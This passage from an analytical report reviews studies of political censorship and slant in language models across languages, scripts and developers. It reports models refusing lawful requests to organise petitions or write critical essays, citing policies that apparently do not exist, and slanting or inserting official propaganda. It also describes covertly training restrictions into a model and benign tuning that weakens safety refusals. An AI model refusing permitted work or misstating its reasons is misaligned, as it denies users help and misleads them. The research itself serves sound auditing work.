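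The other two kinds of text also moved answers in the government's favour, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on web pages still answered yes, while the copy trained on unscripted state news answered no but described a hybrid system. The scripted and unscripted news had similar subjects, dates and lengths, so the government's authorship of the scripted news is the most likely reason it had a larger effect.

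This result shows a causal effect in Llama 2, but it probably overstates the effect in a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the new articles last, and *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*, the researchers' summary for general readers in Good Authority, cautions that recently added documents influence a model more. Llama 2 had also been trained on so little Chinese text that the articles had few other accounts to compete with. In a commercial model, the same kind of text is scattered among trillions of words, and much longer post-training follows. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's slant comes from state-scripted text.

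### Commercial models in Chinese and in other languages

Waight and colleagues looked for the same effect in commercial products by asking GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants picked the answer more favourable to the subject without knowing which prompt had produced it. The assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time when the question was about China and 52.8% when it wasn't. The difference makes it unlikely that the model was simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

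GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, but the researchers found the same tendency in GPT-4o and two Claude models, using an AI judge in place of the assistants. The tendency was stronger in the larger models. Claude Sonnet was more favourable to China in Chinese 68.8% of the time, and the larger Claude Opus 88.2%. Real questions from Chinese-speaking ChatGPT users gave similar results. In a sample of those users' political requests, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so a slanted answer may well reach people other than the user who requested it.

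Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China, so they are unlikely to be favouring Beijing deliberately. Censorship of Chinese text may explain the difference, but people who write in Chinese may also think better of China's government for other reasons, and raters who judge Chinese answers during post-training may have different views from those who judge English ones.

The last study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the people who speak its national language. The researchers chose these countries because domestic media probably supply much of the text about each country's politics in that language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the country's government more favourably in the national language than in English. Where it was freest, the language made little difference or the national-language answers were slightly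 more critical. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so these languages don't make models more favourable to governments in general. But the result is a correlation, and countries with unfree media may differ in many other ways that affect what people write online.

Messing, who co-wrote the paper, describes a rerun on current models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and a pro-government slant was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model the team tested still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases. That comparison is less reliable because the newer models received a system prompt telling them to continue the text directly, according to the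 project's web page *Memorization Evidence*.

The comparisons between languages are also experiments, and they establish that changing the language of a question changes the answer. Attributing that effect to training data is an inference. The Llama experiment supports it by showing that state-scripted text can produce the pattern, and in the 37-country audit the pattern appears where the theory predicts.

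### The same question in two scripts

A comparison between Chinese and English always leaves some doubt about translation, since a neutral word in one language may have a loaded equivalent in the other. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing Simplified with Traditional Chinese characters. Computers encode the two sets differently, so a model receives different input even though the wording is the same.

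They asked seven models from four American companies to "tell me about" 1,147 subjects, including keywords that Chinese platforms block and the names of political prisoners. As a control, they also asked about 491 random nouns. They asked each question ten times.

To measure the answers, the researchers trained a classifier on two encyclopedias. Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, supplied the uncensored examples, and Baidu Baike, which has to follow Chinese censorship rules, supplied the censored ones. The classifier scores any text from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning a closer resemblance to the censored source. It told the two encyclopedias apart almost perfectly, but it could have done that by learning each one's house style. On news articles, a harder test, it correctly labelled 93% of those from Chinese state media and 87% of those from the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*,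 or 91% overall. Those outlets also differ in style as well as in freedom, so a high score shows that an answer resembles text from censored sources but doesn't prove that anything is missing from it.

The researchers also compared refusals and measured how opinionated the answers were, on the theory that censorship makes text blander. These are the results for questions in Chinese:

| Model | More Simplified answers labelled censored? | Simplified answers less opinionated? | Script with more refusals |
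|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes, but also for random nouns | Simplified |
| GPT-4o mini | No | Yes | Traditional |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | Yes, but also for random nouns | Traditional |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | No | Simplified |
| Llama 3.2 | Yes, but also for random nouns | No | No significant difference |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | Yes | Traditional |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | No | Traditional, but also differed for random nouns |

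Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all seven models show censorship bias, but the table supports a more modest conclusion. They counted a significant difference in refusals as possible evidence whichever script had more, and overall the models refused 9,835 prompts in Traditional characters against 7,850 in Simplified. Mainland censorship is an unlikely reason for a model to refuse more often in the script used in Taiwan. The classifier results for the two Claude models were also the opposite of what was expected, with almost none of their Simplified answers labelled as censored but a substantial share of their Traditional ones.

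The evidence is strongest for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models, whose answers in Simplified Chinese resembled censored text on sensitive subjects but not on random nouns. It is weak or mixed for the other models. Models from different companies probably learned from much of the same web, so training text alone doesn't easily explain why they differ this much. Post-training may have reduced the resemblance to censored text in some models or introduced other differences between the scripts.

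The researchers also asked questions in English and requested answers in Chinese. This reduced the bias in most models without removing it, so the language of the answer seems to matter as well as the language of the question. All these models date from 2024, so the table is not a sound basis for choosing between current products.

### Refusals and the developer's country

The evidence for deliberate restriction starts with models' refusals to answer questions. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions to four Chinese models and five American ones, in most cases in 100 separate conversations per model. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from blocked Wikipedia pages.

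When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. Among the American models, the highest rate was 2.8%, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never refused. Refusal rates differed more between developers than between languages, which is the main reason to look beyond training text. If Chinese-language training text caused the refusals, Chinese models should refuse much less often in English, and American models should refuse much more often in Chinese.

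The argument isn't conclusive, because Chinese developers may train on a larger share of Chinese text than American developers do. The Llama experiment found that Chinese text also affects answers in English, so a difference in training data could make Chinese and American models answer differently in both languages. Pan and Xu also counted phrases such as "I do not know" as refusals, but a model might give that answer about a dissident because its training text never mentioned them.

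Pan and Xu also tested the models on 30 less sensitive questions about Chinese politics, and the gap between Chinese and American models was considerably smaller. They argue that a general difference in training data, market or technical ability should have affected those questions too. The result is evidence against a general lack of ability, but it is weaker evidence against the effect of censored training text, because a model that merely learned from the text that survived censorship would also go wrong mainly on sensitive subjects. Waight and colleagues found that scripted wording is concentrated in pages about leaders and political institutions, and Chinese censors particularly suppress material about protests and dissidents.

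Whether a model refuses or gives a slanted answer is better evidence. Training on years of state newspapers could lead a model to call a detention centre a training school, but is much less likely to make it apologise and decline to answer. DeepSeek even refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall near Beijing, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A poorly targeted restriction is a much more plausible cause than a shortage of training text, since the Chinese internet must have plenty of advice about visiting the Great Wall. Liu and colleagues' finding that Chinese models refuse more when the same request concerns China also fits this explanation.

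ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was also the only one based on a version released before China's 2023 measures took effect. This timing suggests that the measures may have led to more refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it was less restricted, and one early model can't establish a trend.

False answers are harder to attribute than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons work. Developers may have trained the model to avoid the truth about him, or it may have lacked information about him and made up a biography. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in the comparison, but two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were within the American range at about 8%.

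Seven of the nine models date from 2023 and the other two from 2025, so these rates describe an earlier generation. Pan and Xu also reached the models through the developers' APIs, where a filter could have produced some of the refusals. Yang and colleagues cite research that located the restrictions of DeepSeek's R1 in its weights, but that doesn't establish whether the other three Chinese models' refusals come from their weights or from a filter.

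### When slant rises and refusals don't

A study that counts only refusals misses slanted answers, so it can make the developer look more important than language. Yang and colleagues measured refusals and slanted answers separately in nine models that handle images, seven from Chinese developers and one each from Meta and Mistral. They asked the models in Chinese and English to describe politically sensitive photographs, or to introduce a person or event by name. They used an AI judge to classify whether each answer was a refusal and whether it reframed the subject in the government's favour.

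The nine models reframed 15.98% of their answers in Chinese and 5.85% in English, and each model's rate was higher in Chinese. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese overall, at 3.38% against 4.87%, but the direction varied from model to model. In the Meta and Mistral models, reframing rose from 1.6% in English to 6.4% in Chinese. Neither company has an obvious reason to promote Beijing's account to people who write in Chinese, so this rise is some of the best evidence in the study for the influence of training text.

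These rates depend on a difficult judgement. Three human experts agreed with one another about reframing only 65% of the time, and the main AI judge caught just 44% of the answers that most of them had flagged. The comparison between languages is more reliable than the rates themselves. Suppose the true rates in Chinese and English are *p* and *q*, and the judge catches a share *s* of the reframed answers in each. It will then report rates of about *sp* and *sq*, and

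*sp / sq = p / q*

so the missed answers cancel out. This works only if the judge is equally good in both languages and rarely flags an innocent answer. The human check supported the second condition, with three false alarms in 200 answers.

Chinese developers' models also reframed more often than the two non-Chinese models, at 12.9% against 4.0%, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the judge. The gap was about threefold with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and 1.6-fold with GPT-5.5. With only two non-Chinese models, the gap wasn't statistically reliable when the researchers treated each model as a single observation.

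A comparison of models from one company suggests that the developer's choices play a larger role. Across four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, reframing rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and 33.0%, while refusals went from 9.0% to 5.4%, 2.0% and 4.6%. Yang and colleagues think a change in post-training could explain this better than unchanged training text could. The generations also differ in size and design, and Alibaba may well have changed the pretraining data too. Anyone who tracked only refusals would have concluded that Qwen was becoming more open.

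Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested the kind of writing that people often ask chatbots to do. They selected 60 political issues from American and Chinese news, half about each country, and combined them with 100 templates such as a request for a letter to the user's boss. Each of four models wrote 36,000 texts, half in Chinese and half in English, and another model classified their stance. The table gives the results for issues about China:

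| Model | Wholly favourable, English | Wholly favourable, Chinese | Refused, English | Refused, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 1.7% | 5.3% |

In Chinese, all four models wrote far more texts that only praised the Chinese side of an issue, but only the two Chinese models refused noticeably more often. In English, the developer's country mattered little. DeepSeek-V3 wrote mostly or wholly critical texts about Chinese issues 34.1% of the time, compared with 33.4% for GPT-4o mini.

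To compare the two influences, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two mixes of answers are. If *p* and *q* are the shares of a given stance in the two mixes and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, then

*D = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)*

with the sums taken over all the stances. *D* is zero when the mixes are identical. Changing the language produced an average divergence of 0.0663, and changing the developer's country produced 0.0559. Language tended to matter more for Chinese issues and the developer for American ones.

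This seems to contradict Pan and Xu, who found a larger effect from the developer. The results probably differ because the studies measured different behaviour on different subjects. Pan and Xu counted refusals to questions about dissidents and suppressed events, which a Chinese developer has good reason to block. Lim and Röttger measured the stance of texts about news issues, some as mild as panda diplomacy. Together, the studies suggest that deliberate restriction explains most of the refusals in Chinese models, while training text explains much of the slant that appears when a user switches to Chinese.

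The two causes are hard to separate, because a developer can also produce slant. In a separate comparison, Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts, in English as well as Chinese. In the recent rerun, Messing reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first of nine current models for favourability to China in both languages. Its English answers included official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy". Such a strong slant in English is hard to attribute to the language of the prompt, although a large share of official text in the training data could contribute to it.

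### What the comparisons can separate

Each design holds some things constant and leaves others mixed together.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| One model with and without extra pretraining | The original model and its later training in answering questions | The effect of the text itself from the effect of seeing it last |
| One model in two languages | All the weights | Censored text, sincere differences of opinion, and post-training in each language |
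| One model in two Chinese scripts | The weights and the wording of the question | Censored text, regional culture, the amount of text, and post-training in each script |
| Models in many national languages | The models and the types of question | Press freedom and anything else that varies with it |
| Models from different developers | The questions and their language | Law, choice of text, post-training, filters and technical ability |

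Researchers could narrow the gap between these designs without access to a company's records. Some Chinese developers publish the pretrained version of a model as well as the finished one. Researchers could give the pretrained version the same plain training in answering questions that Waight and colleagues gave Llama, then compare it with the developer's finished version. A slant in both would suggest that it came from pretraining, while a refusal found only in the finished version would suggest that it came from post-training.

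Even that experiment wouldn't fully separate accident from intention, because developers choose their pretraining data. A Chinese company that filters its text to satisfy the regulator restricts its model deliberately, even if it never trains the model to decline anything. An American company that trains on the same surviving text from the web may unknowingly give its model a similar slant. The two models could give identical answers, so questioning them would not reveal the companies' different motives. To learn the motive, outsiders would need to see a company's data rules or its correspondence with the government.

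### Tuning on local text without meaning to censor

The Llama experiment is the most relevant warning for a company that only wants its model to speak a local language well. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, as a company might for a dialect, and a few thousand articles were enough to shift the model's political answers. Nobody wrote a political rule, so a company could cause a similar shift without intending to.

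Much of what makes localisation useful comes from the same process. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that official health information shapes models' answers in a similar way. This helps a parent who asks in her own language when her baby's next injection is due. A company that removed everything a government has written would also remove the vaccination schedule.

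A company can be selective about which official text it uses. News about leaders and political institutions carries the most risk and is probably the least necessary for teaching a dialect. Blocking government websites would catch little of the copied material, but the company could compare its tuning data with a collection of state news, as the researchers did with CulturaX, and remove close matches. It could also add independent reporting in the same language, including work by journalists abroad.

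Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases, and uses a language that is rare in training data and largely confined to one country. Emirati Arabic is such a language, which is a reason for concern. But Arab state media mostly publish in Modern Standard Arabic, so a collection of everyday dialect conversations might contain little official news. It could still omit subjects that people are afraid to discuss. None of these studies tested a model tuned for the Emirati dialect, and the 37-country audit left out Arabic, which many countries share.

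A company could also train the model to give the same political answers in the dialect as in English. Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove the visible difference between languages but not the institutional influence on the model. Emirati users would get whatever slant the English answers had, and an audit comparing the two languages would no longer detect a problem.

The difference between accidental and deliberate slant becomes smaller once a company has tested its model. Suppose the tuned version describes a jailed critic only in the government's terms, and the customer is pleased with the description. The company didn't plan that answer, but it has decided to keep the slant if it knows about it and releases the model anyway.

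## Whether trained-in restrictions stay within their topic, language and country

The specimen rule for Velmora listed what it did not restrict, including the shooting, the trial and criticism of the police. A developer who trains a restriction into a model can't add such a list. They supply requests paired with restricted answers, and must test the model to find out which other requests it will then treat the same way. Spillover is the effect of a restriction or a tuning run on topics, languages or countries that nobody meant it to reach.

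Some researchers have trained a restriction into a small model and checked where else it appeared, which can show whether the training caused the spillover. Others have tested finished products that people use, but those tests rarely reveal how broad the developer meant a restriction to be, so some apparent spillover may be deliberate.

### From Taiwan to other subjects

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, attracted attention because it avoided politically sensitive subjects even when people ran it on their own computers, where DeepSeek's filters did not apply. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) used R1's answers to test how easily tuning could give another model the same restriction.

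Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning and up to 30 questions about Taiwan, each paired with a stock answer from R1 in favour of Beijing's position. With all 30, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%), although the Taiwan examples made up less than 3% of its training set. With ten, the rate was 82%. Replacing those ten stock answers with one fixed refusal raised the rate to 98.5%, perhaps because a repeated sentence is easier for a model to learn.

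Ordinary tests would not have revealed the change. The model trained on 30 Taiwan examples solved 81.2% of 500 maths problems, compared with 84.6% for a version trained without them, and did slightly better on difficult science questions.

The researchers tested for spillover with 200 questions from ten other categories that are sensitive in China. Censored answers to these questions also became more common as the number of Taiwan examples rose, though the effect was weaker than on Taiwan itself. On questions about biology, chemistry and physics, the model increasingly gave a final answer without writing out its reasoning. R1 does the same when it gives a censored answer, so the model had apparently learned that pattern along with the political content. Its science answers weren't necessarily wrong, but a company that tunes a model to reason would not want it to stop doing so.

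The experiment tested only one small model and used an AI classifier to label answers as censored. The ten other categories were also political topics related to Taiwan. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a restriction can spread to related subjects, but much weaker evidence about whether it spreads to unrelated ones.

R1's own restrictions cover whole subjects rather than particular claims. Naseh and colleagues had another model write 30 questions about each of 96 subjects, which they identified mainly from articles deleted from the Chinese internet. R1 gave a censored answer to every question on 66 of the subjects. The lowest rate was two-thirds, for questions about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign of the late 1950s. DeepSeek may have wanted this breadth, so it isn't clear how much of it is spillover.

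Training a model to restrict political speech may also make its code less secure. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, cites tests of R1 by the security company CrowdStrike. R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time, and mentioning a politically sensitive setting, such as Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%. The programming task had nothing to do with politics. These figures alone can't establish that R1's political training caused the increase.

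### Models that did not inherit the restriction

DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six smaller models by tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples of R1's output. Naseh and colleagues tested all six on 10,030 English questions that R1 had refused or answered with a stock political statement. The smaller models responded that way to only 0.15% to 0.30% of the questions, mostly ones about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

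This is the best evidence that a restriction does not automatically pass from one model to another. It also qualifies the research Ko cites, which found that distilled models had inherited R1's restrictions. Both findings may be right, since restrictions did carry over in a few cases and a classifier that detects refusals and stock statements could miss a subtler slant.

Differences in the training data probably explain why the Taiwan restriction took hold easily and R1's restrictions did not. Thirty examples among 1,030 is about 2.9%, and the same share of 800,000 samples would be more than 23,000. DeepSeek was trying to pass on R1's reasoning skills, so its samples may have included very few political questions. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that a few censored answers slipped in.

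They also tried the questions on DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, and found about 13% of its answers censored. The comparison favours V3 because the researchers had kept only questions that R1 censored, and almost any other model would score lower on those. But this selection is unlikely to account for a fall from 100% to 13%. Two closely related models from one developer can evidently differ greatly in how restricted they are.

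A company that distils another developer's model can't predict from that model's reputation whether its own model will inherit the restrictions. It would learn more by searching its training samples for political answers, since a few dozen may be enough to affect the new model if the tuning set is small.

### From organising to criticism

Liu and colleagues' matched requests test more precisely where restrictions on commercial models begin and end. The 216 political requests cover 18 policies, from the minimum wage to rules on campus speech. In each, an ordinary citizen who supports or opposes the policy asks for help with something lawful and peaceful. In half the requests, the citizen wants help organising other people, for example in a petition, boycott or sit-in. The rest are for help with an essay or article that the citizen will write alone. Each request is set in a city that is in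 China, in a foreign democracy or invented.

These are the refusal rates in English:

| Developers | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Changing the setting from a foreign democracy to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. Refusal rates were similar for foreign and invented settings, so the models weren't simply reacting to place names. This suggests that a restriction can stay fairly close to the country it concerns and doesn't always spread uncontrollably.

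However, the restrictions sometimes extend to other countries. The Chinese models refused almost a quarter of the requests about foreign democracies, while the American models refused none. Most of the refusals came from Doubao, made by TikTok's parent company ByteDance. Doubao refused 61% of these requests, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi refused between 11% and 13%. Those three would probably help a resident of Lyon organise a petition about the French minimum wage, but Doubao might well refuse.

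The Chinese models' refusals also depended on what the citizen wanted to do. These rates average all three settings:

| Citizen's position | Writing alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government's policy | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government's policy | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism and concentrated on posts that could lead to collective action. The models show the same pattern. Refusals rose by 27 points on average when a request involved organising, compared with 15 points when it opposed the government. The models refused to help organise a peaceful pro-government event more often than they refused to help with an essay against the government.

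But they also refused 42% of the requests that only criticised a policy. Because that figure includes foreign and invented places, the rate for criticism of China's government is probably much higher. DeepSeek refused to help with critical essays about as often as with sit-ins. If these restrictions are meant to prevent collective action, they also block much of the criticism that human censors used to let through.

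The models could tell the two kinds of request apart. Liu and colleagues asked them, in Chinese, whether each request involved organising people, and put each request to them in two wordings. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled the solo writing 95.2% of the time. For the 36 requests about organising in China, Doubao refused to give a label in 61 of 72 attempts, though the task did not involve helping with the activity. That refusal is hard to justify even by a censor's standards, and it would hinder a researcher who used Doubao to sort news articles about protests.

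Liu and colleagues suggest several reasons why the refusals are so broad. A developer that fears punishment for a missed violation may prefer a model that refuses too much, safety training on nearby harms may have spread to politics, or the training text may be responsible. Their design can't separate these explanations, and it can't distinguish a restriction in the weights from one in the developer's software. Chinese law alone doesn't easily explain the results, because the American models also refused more often when a request concerned China and when it involved organising.

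### From one language to another

Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o translate their 10,030 English questions into Chinese, Korean and Farsi. R1 gave censored answers to 99.57% of the questions in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. The English rate is 100% because the researchers selected only questions that R1 had censored in English, so the test can't show whether R1 is stricter in English or in Chinese.

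The restriction clearly also applied in Korean and Farsi, but it was weaker. Naseh and colleagues think this may reflect how much attention DeepSeek gave each language when it trained the restrictions. Translation errors or R1's weaker grasp of Farsi could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, an Iranian who asks R1 about Chinese politics in Farsi will usually run into the restriction, but much less reliably than someone who asks in Chinese.

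R1's training is secret, so we can't tell from these figures whether DeepSeek trained the restriction in one language or several. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) controlled the training language in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tuning two models towards left-wing or right-wing views with only English material from party manifestos. They then asked whether the models agreed with statements from European voting guides, presented in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

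After tuning in English, the models' opinions moved almost equally in all five languages. Their answers had already been similar across languages before the tuning, but that could have been a coincidence. If a model had separate opinions for each language, training in English should have moved only its English answers.

The result suggests that a political slant added in one major European language will appear in others. It is less informative about refusals, which the study didn't measure, or about languages with little training text. English dominates most models' training, so a slant added through English may carry over to other languages more than one added through Emirati Arabic. None of these studies tested whether political tuning in a Gulf dialect changes a model's answers in English.

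*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why restrictions carry over only partly from one language to another. In models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, refusals in English and in other languages depended partly on a small set of shared internal pathways.

A restriction can also change form between languages. When Liu and colleagues repeated their requests in Chinese, organising raised the Chinese models' refusals by about 29 points, almost the same as in English. But the refusal gap between China and foreign democracies shrank from 62 points to 18, partly because 23% of political answers in Chinese were deflections, compared with 2% in English. The researchers coded a bare referral to official channels as a refusal, so these deflections are mostly evasive or heavily qualified answers that gave some help.

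When Liu and colleagues counted the deflections as failures to help, the gap in Chinese widened to 32 points. The Chinese figures are preliminary because the team had not yet resolved the disagreements between its two AI coders.

### When harmless tuning changes refusals

A tuning run can also affect restrictions that its developer did not mean to change. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They generated 1,000 harmless requests with answers in English and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then tuned six small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on one language at a time. With repeated runs and different settings, they had 357 models, including the six originals.

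They then gave the models 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, such as instructions for making a bomb. Each model received them in English and in the language of its tuning. The table gives the share of these requests that the three smallest models complied with, before and after tuning:

| Model and tuning language | Asked in English | Asked in the tuning language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, Portuguese | 30.2% before, 72.0% after | 17.7% before, 60.3% after |
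| Gemma 3 1B, Hindi | 30.2% before, 76.8% after | 16.6% before, 42.0% after |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Portuguese | 34.5% before, 49.5% after | 13.2% before, 25.8% after |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi | 34.5% before, 50.5% after | 23.0% before, 13.7% after |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Portuguese | 83.2% before, 72.5% after | 65.7% before, 43.0% after |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Hindi | 83.2% before, 36.5% after | 42.3% before, 4.8% after |

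Tuning on the same harmless material made Gemma comply more and Qwen comply less. Qwen's lower compliance may partly reflect damage to the model, because it also became less helpful with innocent requests. Llama tuned in Hindi became safer in Hindi but less safe in English.

A larger Gemma model with 4 billion parameters barely changed after tuning in English, but after tuning in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. A developer that tuned and tested the model only in English would have concluded that the tuning material was safe.

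The tests used small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and concerned general safety rather than politics. A limited check on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters also found changes that varied by model and language, but commercial chatbots can be far larger. The researchers used fairly strong training settings in their main runs, although gentler ones also changed the models' behaviour. These results don't show that tuning ChatGPT for a dialect would make it more or less willing to criticise a government.

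It does give a company good reason to check whether tuning changes its model's political refusals. If these refusals respond to tuning in the same uneven way, a run meant only to teach a dialect could weaken a refusal that the law requires or strengthen one that nobody asked for. The company would need to test the model in that dialect before and after the run, because English tests and results from other models would not reliably predict the change.

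### Users outside the country concerned

Liu and colleagues found that a trained restriction can respond to a country named in the request. But unless the service tells the model where the user is, the restriction affects a user in Brisbane the same way as one in Bangkok. The Oversight Board designed its experiment in March 2026 around users like the one in Brisbane, so all its requests came from Australia. The models refused requests for critical flyers and limericks more than twice as often when the country concerned had restrictive speech laws as when it had permissive ones.

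The permissive group was Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The restrictive group was Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Türkiye. The Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group as for the permissive group, after allowing for differences between models, places and the people or institutions criticised. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

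The overall gap also conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive group | Refused, restrictive group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Only one of the two Gemini models had a gap, so the gap is avoidable, and a policy that applied to every Google model can't explain it. These results are for the versions tested and may not hold for later ones.

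National law doesn't fit the pattern perfectly either. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, but requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive countries. Türkiye enforces laws against insulting its leaders, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer the Board requested against President Erdoğan. The models may be responding to how sensitive a place seems in their training, which often but not always matches its laws.

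Several models cited policies that, as far as the Board could tell, did not exist to justify their refusals. Gemini 3 Pro declined three of five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and in one case said it did not produce protest flyers or criticise specific world leaders. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer against Xi, and one refusal mentioned that such material could be illegal in China, although the request came from Australia. A user who believes in a blanket policy has no reason to suspect that the refusal depended on the country.

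The Board examined only the models' outputs and could not determine what caused the gap. It suspects that training text produced some of the weaker patterns and later training produced the more consistent ones.

Concern for users' safety is one plausible influence. The Board also asked models whether there were good reasons to join protests against each government. When they answered no for a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries, though models' explanations are poor evidence of cause. Models were also generally more likely to refuse a flyer than a limerick, which fits the effect of organising that Liu and colleagues found. A developer could train a model to avoid putting people in danger and end up with one that refuses to help an Australian protest against the Thai king, without anyone having followed instructions from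 the Thai government.

### Official Chinese positions in answers about other countries

CEIAS looked for spillover in the content of answers rather than in refusals. In April 2026, it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin. The questions covered subjects ranging from food to the treatment of political opponents. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how much unnecessary material about China had displaced discussion of the country in question.

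All four models answered questions about other countries' food, geography and education normally, but some changed the subject when the question was political. Asked about Australia's view of the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence on Australia, then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. It made no difference whether a country was friendly or hostile to China.

For the ten most affected subjects, CEIAS reports these rates of substantial insertion, leaving out the questions about Taiwan as a place:

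| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

On average, the rate rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. This overstates the spillover somewhat, because the affected subjects include each country's policy on Taiwan, where some mention of China is unavoidable and Beijing has a firm position. The question about how each country treats its political opposition is a cleaner test, and its rate was 23% in English and 65% in Mandarin.

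The method is enough to show that the problem exists, but the rates are rough. CEIAS asked each question once per language and used an AI grader instead of a panel of people who didn't know which model had answered. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosts that may add their own system prompts or run modified versions, so the study can't show that the cause is in the models' weights. Still, a few scoring mistakes are very unlikely to explain such large differences between subjects and languages, and a grader doesn't need expertise to recognize that an answer about Australia has turned into praise for the Communist Party.

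CEIAS attributes the pattern to China's AI rules, a reasonable suspicion that it did not test. The slogans could also come from state-scripted text in the training data, which would help explain why they are more common in Mandarin. Qwen's steady rate is evidence against any explanation that treats Chinese models as a group.

Other evidence suggests that some models treat China favourably without doing the same for other countries. A China Media Project investigation of Qwen3, cited by CEIAS, found internal instructions to be positive about China but neutral about the United States, Kenya and Belgium. DeepSeek-R1's support for Beijing also did not extend to all restrictive governments. On the Oversight Board's opinion questions, it gave favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time, but about Türkiye's only 2% of the time.

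Refusals may also be more confined to their intended country than slanted answers are. In English, DeepSeek and Kimi refused only 11% of Liu and colleagues' requests about foreign democracies. CEIAS found official Chinese material in about a quarter of DeepSeek's answers on sensitive subjects and a third of Kimi's. The studies used different tasks and, at least for Kimi, different model versions, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the models had become more restrictive about every country's politics, the Mandarin results might also help explain why the gap between China and other countries was smaller when Liu and colleagues asked in Chinese.

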